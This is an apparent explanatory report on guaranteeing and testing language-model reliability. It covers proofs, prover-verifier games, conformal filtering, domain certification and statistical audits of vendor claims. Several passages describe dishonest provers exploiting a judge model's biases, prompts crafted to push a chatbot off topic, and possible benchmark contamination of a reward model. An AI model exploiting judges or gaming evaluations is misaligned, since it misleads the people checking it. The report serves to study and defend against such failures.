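This result is encouraging for verification because the proved part held up under heavy attack. It also shows why a buyer should ask for the specification and the list of assumptions along with the proof. In a report by Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, similarly says that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more defects in the verified code.

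A good specification is useful even without formal proofs. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule that the program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that, using informal correctness proofs, the model found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the code and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Using ordinary code review, it found 11 without being given the rule and 20 with it. Much of the difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do.

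This problem is smaller in mathematics because important statements there are usually short and widely understood. Experts could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. A specification for a large program may be long and involve many choices that only the program's users can settle. Software verification veterans June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn in the Inc. Russia report that leaving these choices to AI may give developers a false sense of security.

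### When the verifier is also a trained model

Many tasks have no formal specification. For these, some researchers train the verifier too. In a prover-verifier game, a powerful model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier), which learns from labelled examples which claims to accept. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of checking whether code matches a description in ordinary English. A weak but trusted model questions a strong one about the code, then accepts or rejects the code.

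Researchers hope that training will settle into an equilibrium, where the verifier's way of deciding is the best available given how the prover will respond, and that this equilibrium will be a sound proof system. Anil and colleagues, who introduced these games in 2021, showed that this happens under certain restrictions, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message for the same input. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that it can fail without those restrictions. In their counterexample, a valid proof system exists, but being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

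The difficulty comes partly from the usual training objective, which is an average. Suppose 1% of the claims in training are false in a way that the verifier can't detect. Accepting all of them lowers its accuracy by only one percentage point, but a dishonest prover could make exactly those claims every time. Hammond and Adam-Day also consider training on the worst case instead of the average. That is closer to soundness, but developers can only measure the worst case among the examples they have.

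Training of this kind can still be useful. Hammond and Adam-Day report that when Kirchner and colleagues trained language models in such a game in 2024, the prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But that improvement was only measured, and soundness needs a proof that also covers provers nobody has tried. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that language models acting as judges can favour an answer for its length or position, which a prover could exploit. They therefore accept a model as a checker only if there is a limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the prover does. In their stress tests, a verifier model rejected most, but not all, of the wrong answers that another model was instructed to defend, so it is much less reliable than the program that checks common divisors.

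### Proofs about the network itself

Certified training looks for weights that allow a program to prove how the network behaves on a whole range of inputs, rather than proving each answer. The simplest version calculates with intervals. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then $2x_1 - x_2$ must lie between 0.7 and 1.3. Repeating this for every layer gives limits on the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, no input in the range can change the label. Training rewards the network for keeping that lowest score far enough above the others.

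The limits usually become looser with every layer, because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. For example, $x - x$ is always zero, but if $x$ lies in a range of width 0.2, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are especially hard to handle this way because their attention layers multiply varying quantities together.

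Certificates for transformers have mostly covered small text classifiers and narrow properties, such as keeping the same label when someone replaces a word with a synonym. Hammond and Adam-Day wrote in 2024 that traditional verification does not scale to the most powerful systems. By 2026, certified training had not produced a proof that a large language model answers questions truthfully. Such a proof would first require someone to define a truthful answer as a mathematical condition on the network's outputs, which faster methods alone would not provide.

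## What can filtering after training guarantee?

A filter can guarantee that no more than a chosen share of answers contain a false claim, even in ordinary prose that no program can prove correct. The guarantee holds on average, for questions like the ones used to set up the filter. The filter has to delete text to meet it. In one early experiment, raising the share of error-free biographies from about 25% to 80% required deleting about half of their claims.

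### Setting a threshold with checked answers

Most of these guarantees come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns almost any score, even a crude one, into a limit on errors. Suppose people have checked every claim in 100 of a model's past answers, and a scoring program has rated how likely each claim is to be true. For each answer, we record the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would have removed all the errors from that answer.

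We now want one threshold for future answers that leaves at most a 10% chance of an error. With $n$ checked answers and an error level of $\alpha$, we sort the $n$ numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For 100 answers and 10%, this is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, rounded up to 91, so the threshold is the 91st smallest number.

The highest score among a new answer's false claims is unknown, but if the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, that score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. In that case every false claim scores below the threshold, and the filter deletes them all.

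The argument works even if the scores are random, although the filter would then delete nearly everything. Better scores only reduce how many true claims it deletes along with the false ones.

Strict error levels need many checked answers, because with $n$ of them the method cannot go below $1/(n+1)$. A shop that wants 99.9% of its replies to be free of errors needs at least 999 checked answers. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest number on the list, so a single false claim with a very high score in those answers would make the filter delete almost everything in later replies.

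### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on answers from GPT-4. The model split each answer into separate claims, then wrote five additional answers to the same question. A claim scored higher if more of the additional answers supported it. The method deleted claims that scored below the threshold, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a final answer. The guarantee assumes that this merging adds no new claims.

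The researchers checked 50 answers in each of three subjects themselves because they had found many errors in crowd-workers' labels from earlier studies. Biographies improved most, as described above. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, deleting about 10% of the steps produced a similar gain.

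The filtered biographies were often still useful. The filter removed the date of birth and a claim about award nominations from the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the outline of his career. It removed everything from the biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the reply recommended a search engine instead.

### What the average hides

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so errors can still be concentrated in one group, like the gift-card customers in the shop example. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) found this pattern in biographies of 8,516 people. Filtered answers were substantially less likely to meet the target if the person's Wikipedia page had few views. About a fifth of the pages had fewer than 1,000 views a month.

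The guarantee is also an average over the sets of checked answers a developer might have collected. In practice, a developer usually collects one set and keeps the resulting threshold. With 100 independent answers, that threshold's true success rate is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%.

The guarantee also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists everyday changes that can break this assumption, including different phrasing, a new model, or a new program for splitting answers into claims. A shop therefore needs a newly checked set of answers when its supplier updates the model.

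### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian and colleagues addressed the uneven errors by letting the threshold depend on the question. A developer chooses groups in advance, such as medical topics, and the method guarantees the error level within each group. It cannot guarantee the error level for every individual question, because without strong assumptions that would require deleting practically everything.

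To keep more true claims, the researchers trained the scoring function. They combined four existing scores with adjustable weights, set a threshold on one part of the data and counted how many claims remained after filtering another part. They then adjusted the weights to increase that count. Changing the weights also moves the threshold, but they proved that under mild conditions they could calculate how far it moves. This let them include the filtering step in training. They set the final threshold with separate data, so the guarantee still holds.

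On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the error level at 10%, the trained scores raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. That is a large gain, but the filter still deleted most of the claims.

A developer can instead decide how much of an answer to keep and accept a weaker guarantee. When Cherian and colleagues aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, the stated probability that an answer was free of errors fell to between 50% and 85%, depending on the question. For example, the filter deleted almost all of an answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine when the required probability was 90%, but kept almost all of it at 63%. The stated probabilities closely matched the measured rates, but a patient might reasonably ignore medical advice with a 37% chance of containing an error.

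The medical results also depend on how the researchers defined an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and a language model had written some of those answers. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with these labels, which may differ from the medical facts.

### Choosing whole answers

Deleting claims can leave an answer unfinished. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, a problem asks for $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong and answered $3i$. The filter removed the mistake but left the reader to finish calculating $i + i^{-25} + i$.

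*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) avoids this by accepting or rejecting whole answers. A second model estimates how likely each claim is to be true if the earlier ones are, and the answer's score is the product of these estimates. For example, ten claims at 98% each give a score of about 0.82. The system samples only from answers that score above a threshold. This resembles the ideal constrained model described earlier, except that it uses an unreliable score instead of a strict rule.

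Some questions have no answer above the threshold, so the method adds "I don't know" as an option with a fixed starting weight of 10%. If $k$ of 20 drafts pass and $w$ of those are wrong, the probability of returning a wrong answer is

$$\frac{0.9\,w/20}{0.1 + 0.9\,k/20}.$$

When ten drafts pass and two of them are wrong, the system gives a wrong answer 16% of the time and abstains 18% of the time. When only one draft passes, it abstains 69% of the time. The researchers chose the threshold so that the average error rate over checked questions, plus a small safety margin, stayed below the target.

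They compared this method with deleting claims, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Both methods met their error targets. On maths problems, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60% error-free answers. The solutions the new method did give became more complete as the target rose. A language model acting as judge also rated the new method's biographies as more complete and helpful than those produced by deletion.

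However, the new method abstained more often, and deletion scored higher when the judge's average for biographies included abstentions. The guarantee also counts every abstention as a correct answer, which can make it look stronger than it is. If a system abstains on half of all questions and gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, a fifth of its answers are wrong. In the biography test, the answers the new method gave were slightly less likely to be free of errors than those left by deletion.

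### Asking several times

A simpler approach is to ask the same question repeatedly. If each try has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that five independent tries all fail is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) builds on this calculation. But a right answer among the five is only useful if someone can identify it, because an answer picked at random still has a 70% chance of being right, the same as asking once.

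They therefore add a judge, another language model that accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose it accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. It then accepts 60% of all answers, and

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.25}{0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25} = 12.5\%$$

of those are wrong. Further tries do not improve this figure. They only make it more likely that the judge accepts something.

More votes reduce the share of wrong answers if the votes are independent. If 17 further judges of the same quality vote on each accepted answer and the majority decides, the share falls to about 0.18%. With five tries, this takes about 60 language model calls per question, and about 2.6% of questions get no accepted answer.

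The test results matched these formulas closely, but the researchers had built independence into the tests. Their judge was a program that took the true verdict and flipped it at random a quarter of the time. The tasks were also simple, such as finding the sixth word of a sentence.

In practice, a model often repeats the same error across tries. Suppose it always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Five tries will then all fail on 30% of the questions, and so will a hundred. Repeated votes by one judge can share errors too. If the judge wrongly treats the shop's refund period as 60 days, it will probably make the same mistake in all 17 votes.

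### Certifying one question at a time

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses repeated answers to estimate the error rate on a single question. An automatic verifier checks each answer. After $n$ answers with an observed error rate of $\hat R_n$, the true rate lies within

$$\hat R_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

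with probability $1-\delta$, however many answers the system decides to sample. If the whole range is below the permitted error rate, the system samples one more answer and returns it. Otherwise it eventually abstains.

This gives a guarantee for the question at hand, which conformal prediction does not, but it can require a very large number of answers. With $\delta$ at 5%, certifying an error rate below 10% takes about 300 answers without an error, and certifying one below 0.1% takes about 3.4 million. A formula better suited to rare errors would reduce the 3.4 million to about 3,000, which is still too many for one customer's question.

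Mohandas tested the method with a permitted error rate of 40%. It answered all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, and the verifier found no errors in the answers it returned. However, the formula requires at least 17 answers to certify an easy question and at least 7 to reject a hard one, while the reported averages are 9.3 and 6.1. These results are therefore weak evidence that the method works as described.

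The guarantee also relies on the verifier being right. A shop with a reliable verifier can simply return an answer that has passed the check, whereas Mohandas's method returns a new answer that the verifier has not checked.

### Keeping a model on topic

The guarantees so far assume that users ask the usual kinds of questions. But someone who wants a shop's chatbot to write an essay or give tax advice will look for unusual prompts that make it do so. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt.

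Their system adds a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject. The main model $L$ writes a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$, and the guide $G$ calculates how probable that reply is without seeing the prompt. The system accepts the reply only if

$$L(y \mid x) \leq 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $k$ sets the strictness. It tries up to $T$ times before abstaining.

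The system outputs a reply only if it passes this test, and the main model writes that reply with probability $L(y \mid x)$ on each try. The total probability of the reply is therefore at most $T \cdot 2^{kN}\,G(y)$. The prompt does not appear in this limit, so no prompt can raise it. For example, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 1%, and $k$ is 4, a system with one try produces that reply with probability at most about $10^{-16}$.

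The researchers tested systems for Shakespeare, computing news and medicine. When the thresholds rejected 10% of on-topic text, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts had limits below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% without a filter. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic test text, and to 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

These limits apply to each text separately, so the guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. If there are $10^{12}$ possible off-topic replies, each with a limit of $10^{-10}$, the limits add up to 100. Since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, that sum doesn't restrict the total chance of going off topic. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that calculating a useful total is impractical.

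A reply can also be on topic but wrong. The guide might accept "Once a year" as an answer about tax reports, and would then also accept it when someone asks how often to shower. The guide could stop the shop's assistant from writing essays, but probably not from offering a full refund on day 45.

### Can a program detect every hallucination?

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether a detector could learn to recognise hallucinations from correct examples alone. They adapt Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an adversary picks a secret language $K$ and reveals its strings one at a time. The detector can also check whether the model can produce any given string. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model produces anything outside $K$.

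They prove that this is possible only for lists of languages on which an algorithm could also identify $K$, which excludes most interesting lists. The adversary's trick with evenly spaced integers, described earlier, works here too. Suppose the model can produce every integer. As long as $K$ might have a first term, the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates. Each time it does, the adversary reveals the next lower integer and continues upwards. If this goes on forever, $K$ is the set of all integers, so the model never hallucinated and the detector was wrong infinitely often.

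The problem disappears if the detector also receives labelled errors. Suppose the adversary must eventually list every string, marked as correct or incorrect. The detector can then check whether the model can produce any string marked as incorrect so far. If the model hallucinates, such a string will eventually appear, and from then on the detector will always report that the model hallucinates. This works for every countable list of languages.

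Like Kalavasis and colleagues, Karbasi and colleagues see this as support for training with expert feedback. The theorem explains why examples of errors are so valuable, but not how many a practical detector needs. It also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while a customer wants to know whether a particular reply is correct. Conformal filters already use labelled errors, since setting their threshold requires people to find the false claims in past answers. They avoid the impossibility result by aiming to limit the average error rate rather than to detect hallucinations perfectly.

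### How filtering compares with training

The methods in this section differ in cost, in how much they withhold and in what they guarantee:

| Method | Extra work per question | What users lose | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting claims | Five more answers, plus scoring | About half of the claims in biographies at an 80% target | Average share of answers with a false claim |
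| Choosing whole answers | 20 scored drafts | More questions go unanswered | Average share of wrong answers, counting abstentions as correct |
| Repeated tries with a judge | About 60 calls in the example above | Questions where the judge accepts nothing | Errors on one question, if tries and votes are independent |
| Chance-constrained inference | At least 17 checked answers for a 40% limit | Questions it cannot certify | Error rate on one question |
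| Domain certification | One small extra model | 6.7 points on a medical test at $10^{-5}$ | Probability of each off-topic text |

Training takes much more work at the start than filtering, but a trained model usually needs no extra calls for each question. Training can also lose less content. Meta's factuality training and a small penalty for wrong answers on maths problems each roughly halved errors while losing little or no correct content. But those were measured averages, whereas conformal filtering provides a proven limit on errors, at least while new questions resemble the ones used to calibrate it.

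None of the filtering studies compared its method with a model trained for the same purpose, and the experiments used different models and questions, so their results do not show which approach gives more benefit for the same effort. Training and filtering can work together, since a filter has less to delete if the model makes fewer errors. If training alone brought the share of biographies with an error below 10%, a filter set to that level would need to delete almost nothing. The developer would have to set the filter's threshold after training, using newly checked answers, because a threshold chosen for the old model does not apply to the new one.

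## How can an outsider test a claim of near-perfect reliability?

An outsider can test a claim of near-perfect reliability by giving the product enough fresh questions and counting its errors. To support a claim of 99.99%, the product has to answer about 30,000 questions without an error. Testing requires no access to the model's weights or training data, so test results are often the only evidence a buyer can collect without the vendor's help.

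### How many tests does a claim need?

Suppose each reply is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in $n$ replies is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A product with error rate $p$ has a chance of about $e^{-pn}$ of getting through $n$ independent trials without an error. If $p$ is $3/n$, that chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, and it is even smaller for a higher error rate. After $n$ trials with no errors, $3/n$ is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For a claim of 99.99% reliability, the bound has to be 0.0001, so $n$ is 30,000.

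If one of the $n$ replies we test turns out to be wrong, we calculate the probability of seeing at most one error, which is about $e^{-pn}(1+pn)$ when the true error rate is $p$. This equals 5% when $pn$ is 4.74, so we need about 47,000 replies to support the same claim of an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Claimed reliability | Replies needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
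| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The tester has to decide in advance how many errors to allow. If a tester plans to check 30,000 replies but extends the test to 47,000 after finding one error, a product that errs once in 10,000 replies has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

These tests often reject true claims. A product with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 will fail the 30,000-reply test 95% of the time. A product with one-tenth that error rate has only a 74% chance of passing. Allowing one error in 47,000 replies raises that chance to 92%. Reliably telling an error rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 takes about 157,000 replies.

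Disproving a claim of near-perfect reliability takes far fewer tests than confirming one. If a product really errs once in 10,000 replies, the chance of two or more errors in the first 1,000 is less than 0.5%, so seeing two would be strong evidence against that claimed rate.

### Succeeding every time

Small error rates add up over long jobs. An agent that completes 99% of its tasks correctly has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of completing 100 in a row. To complete 100 in a row 99% of the time, it can fail only about once in 10,000 tasks. These figures assume that failures are independent. A buyer can avoid that assumption by testing whole jobs, and 300 jobs of 100 tasks without a failure would support the 99% figure.

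*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents. In one part of the test, the agent handles returns and exchanges for a simulated customer of an online shop. It succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the one state that the policy allows and its replies contain the required information. *τ-bench* introduced a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works, but an agent serving a real customer gets only one attempt.

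If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible choices of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, for instance, pass^8 is about 35%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is easier to manage, because a shop can identify the tasks it fails and give them to staff. Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success but second on pass^20.

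Buyers should ask how a vendor calculated its reliability figure. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 was 11.75%. The paper uses a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 rather than 0.

Repeating a question also gives weaker evidence than asking a new one. GPT-5.2's average success rate was 46.3%, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point if all 10,140 attempts were independent. The paper resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 attempts together, and got a margin of about 3.2 points, so the attempts gave only about as much information as 960 independent ones. Similarly, asking 300 questions 100 times each does not provide the 30,000 independent trials needed to support a claim of 99.99% reliability.

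### Lessons from software that must almost never fail

Aircraft makers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

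Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by fixing each error they found and extrapolating the improvement. But testing tends to reveal the most frequent errors first, so each further improvement takes longer. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long test without failures.

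Researchers also hoped to achieve near-perfect reliability by combining several programs. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli showed that establishing this independence takes as much testing as establishing the reliability of the whole system. And when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

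A vendor who combines a model that errs once in 1,000 replies with a checker that misses one error in 1,000 cannot assume an error rate of one in a million, because the model and the checker may fail on the same questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. To support the one-in-a-million claim by testing, the vendor would need about three million error-free replies from the combined system.

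Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a test without failures says about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system with $n$ error-free replies will give another $m$ without an error is roughly

$$\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After 30,000 error-free replies, the shop in our example has a 75% chance of getting through a month of 10,000 questions without an error, and a 50% chance of getting through three such months. An observer needs other evidence to justify more confidence, and a vendor's record adds little. If all ten of a vendor's earlier products met their targets, then by similar reasoning the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same.

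However, Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly. About 16 days of testing could show that a system meets their aircraft standard if it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A refund assistant is closer to this case than to an autopilot, because a computer can generate replies much faster than customers ask questions, and one error in 10,000 is a modest target by aviation standards. But someone still has to decide whether each reply is right, which takes 500 hours for 30,000 replies at a minute each.

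Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that cheap computing had made very large tests possible. The main doubt then becomes whether the test software and the method for judging answers can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. Testing can therefore support a claim of 99.99% reliability for refund replies, but a claim of perfection would need a proof.

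### What can invalidate a test?

The arithmetic assumes that the test questions are a random sample of real ones, but a vendor who picks the questions can avoid the difficult ones. Published questions are a problem too, because the model may have seen the answers in training. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a way to detect this in tests whose published answers contain mistakes. After researchers correct the mistakes, a model that memorised the old answers will keep repeating them, so its accuracy on those questions should fall. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that one leading reward model (a model that scores answers during training) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels he detected, while similar models agreed with only 38%. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the test in training or having been tuned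 too closely to it.

Wrong answer keys are common enough to make many benchmarks useless for measuring near-perfect reliability. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from 15 popular benchmarks to several models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer didn't match the answer key. They removed 26 of 300 school maths problems from GSM8K and 86 of 250 questions from HotpotQA as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions and keys explained more than half of the models' apparent errors.

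But on most of the corrected benchmarks, every leading model of January 2025 still got at least one question wrong. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, and "it got full of ink". Most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Developers had been retiring such benchmarks when scores reached about 95%, because they assumed the remaining errors were mostly faults in the test.

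More recent audits have found the same problem on harder material. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed the benchmark or its grading for 148 of them and the model for four. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited tests in which answers must follow a written policy, as the shop's answers must. It found that the process that checked the reference answers sometimes made the same mistake as the process that produced them, so the check could not reveal it.

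Reviewing only the apparent errors makes a product look better than it is. If the answer key contains the same error as the model's reply, the reply counts as correct and nobody reviews it. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses questions where every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. A tester should therefore also review a random sample of the replies that passed.

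Automatic judges can miss errors even when the answer key is right. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of an image-recognition benchmark, automatic judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a person found. If a judge missed a third of a product's errors at random, a claim of 99.99% reliability would need 45,000 replies with no detected errors instead of 30,000. A judge that never detects a certain kind of error is worse, because a larger test will not reveal those errors. Judges can also reject correct replies. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of them, people have to review about 300 false alarms in a test of 30,000.

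Even accurate results apply only to the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. If 1% of the shop's customers pay with gift cards, a random sample of 30,000 questions includes about 300 from them. Even if all 300 are answered correctly, the upper bound on the error rate for gift cards is still 1%. The total count also doesn't distinguish minor errors from severe ones, whereas Rabanser and colleagues treat the severity of failures as a separate part of reliability.

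Finally, a result applies only to the version tested. Pan and colleagues write that the evidence is no longer valid when the model, its documents or its tools change, and that even a new prompt requires retesting. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs both versions several times on the same tasks and counts the tasks that only one version solves every time, to check for a decline after such a change. Suppose 15 tasks became unreliable and 4 became reliable. If the change made no difference to reliability, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

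### Using the owner's help without trusting it

Grading often takes more resources than any other part of a test, and the model's owner can usually do more of it than an auditor can. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can use the owner's grading without trusting the owner.

Suppose the owner claims that people would rate 70% of its model's replies as helpful. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true figure is within 1 percentage point of 70%, and reject it if the difference is more than 6 points. The gap $g$ between these limits is 5 points, or 0.05. An auditor working alone has to grade on the order of $1/g^2$ replies, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many. In the simplest protocol with the owner's help, the auditor grades on the order of $1/g$:

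1. The auditor collects on the order of $1/g^2$ real questions at random and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, grades the replies and returns every grade.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close enough to the claim.
4. The auditor picks about $12/g$ of the questions at random, runs the model on them, grades the replies and rejects the claim if any grade differs from the owner's.

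The owner must return the grades before learning which ones the auditor will check. If the true figure is beyond the outer limit and the sample is typical, the owner has to falsify more than $g/4$ of the grades to make the average fit. Each check then has more than a $g/4$ chance of finding a false grade, so the chance that all $12/g$ checks miss is below $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. There is also a small chance that the sample is misleading.

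With a gap of 5 points and at most a 10% chance of accepting a false claim, the auditor grades 240 replies instead of about 2,400, and the owner grades about 11,800. With a gap of 1 point, the auditor grades 1,200 replies instead of about 60,000, and the owner grades about 295,000.

The auditor still has to collect on the order of $1/g^2$ fresh questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this for middling rates like 70%. With a smaller sample, the auditor cannot tell apart two groups of customers whose ratings differ only slightly, so a dishonest owner with one group could behave exactly as an honest owner with the other group would and go undetected.

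Computer-generated questions reduce the amount of grading each auditor must do. Everyone can use the same public program to generate questions from random numbers, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model. The owner then grades the whole set once, and any number of auditors can check the result by grading on the order of $1/g$ replies each. But the result applies only to the generated questions. If the probability of an event can differ by up to 0.01 between generated and real questions, the error rate on real questions could be one percentage point higher than the certified rate. That difference is 100 times the error rate that a claim of 99.99% reliability allows.

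Disagreement between graders also limits what the protocol can detect. If the owner's and the auditor's graders disagree on an average share $\kappa$ of replies, the usable gap shrinks from $g$ to $g - 2\kappa$, which must be positive for the protocol to work. With $g$ at 5 points and 2% disagreement, only 1 point remains, and the auditor has to grade roughly 25 times as many replies. In the test by Amatya and colleagues described earlier, two people agreed on only 78% of factual claims. At that rate, the protocol could not detect any gap smaller than 44 points.

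The owner's help does not reduce the number of replies an auditor must check when the claimed error rate is close to zero. Couteau and colleagues note that an auditor working alone can then accept the claim after checking about $3/g$ replies and finding no errors, which is the same rule as before. For a gap $g$ of one in 10,000, this means 30,000 replies, whereas the spot checks alone would need 120,000. The method is more useful for mid-range figures that a vendor may quote alongside its error rate, such as the share of replies that people find helpful.

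### Letting two rivals check each other

An auditor can do even less grading if two parties with opposing interests help. In *Refereed Learning* (2026), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman consider an auditor who must choose the more accurate of two models. Each model has a party promoting it, and at least one party is honest.

In the basic version, the auditor sends both parties the same sample of questions. Each party reports both models' answers and the correct answers. If the reports are identical, the auditor can rely on them, because one party is honest. If they differ, the auditor checks one disputed item and then uses the report of the party that was right about it. The auditor therefore has to verify at most one item, which matters if doing so takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

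Comparing two very accurate models is harder because they give the same answer to almost every question. Canetti and colleagues therefore have the parties supply a random sample drawn only from the questions on which the models differ, and the auditor can verify that the sample is fair. The computation the parties need may grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and the paper proves that no general method can avoid this.

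The shop could use the basic version to compare two vendors, since each has a reason to expose the other's errors. But it would learn only which assistant is better, and both could still be worse than advertised. The method also fails if both vendors lie about the same item, or if the policy doesn't settle which answer is right.

### A test for one vendor's claim

Suppose a new vendor offers the shop an assistant and claims that it answers at least 97% of refund questions and gets fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers wrong. The shop could test the claim as follows:

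1. **Define an error.** The shop and the vendor agree in writing that an answer is wrong if it offers anything other than what the policy allows. They settle unclear cases, such as whether a replacement restarts the refund period, and count abstentions separately.
2. **Fix the product.** The vendor names the exact version of the model, prompt, documents, filters and settings that it will sell. It cannot change any of them until the test ends.
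3. **Draw the questions.** The shop has about 120,000 questions from the past year that the vendor has never seen. A lottery result published after step 2 determines a random selection of 49,500, with no more than one from each customer. At 97% coverage, this gives about 48,000 answers.
4. **Test the checker.** A program works out the correct offer from the order records and compares it with the assistant's answer. Before relying on it, the shop gives it 300 plausible wrong answers, such as a full refund on day 45. If it catches them all, it probably misses less than 1% of such errors, which the extra answers beyond 47,400 allow for.
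5. **Run the test.** The shop sends each question once, through the same channel that customers will use. People who don't work for the vendor review every answer the program rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.
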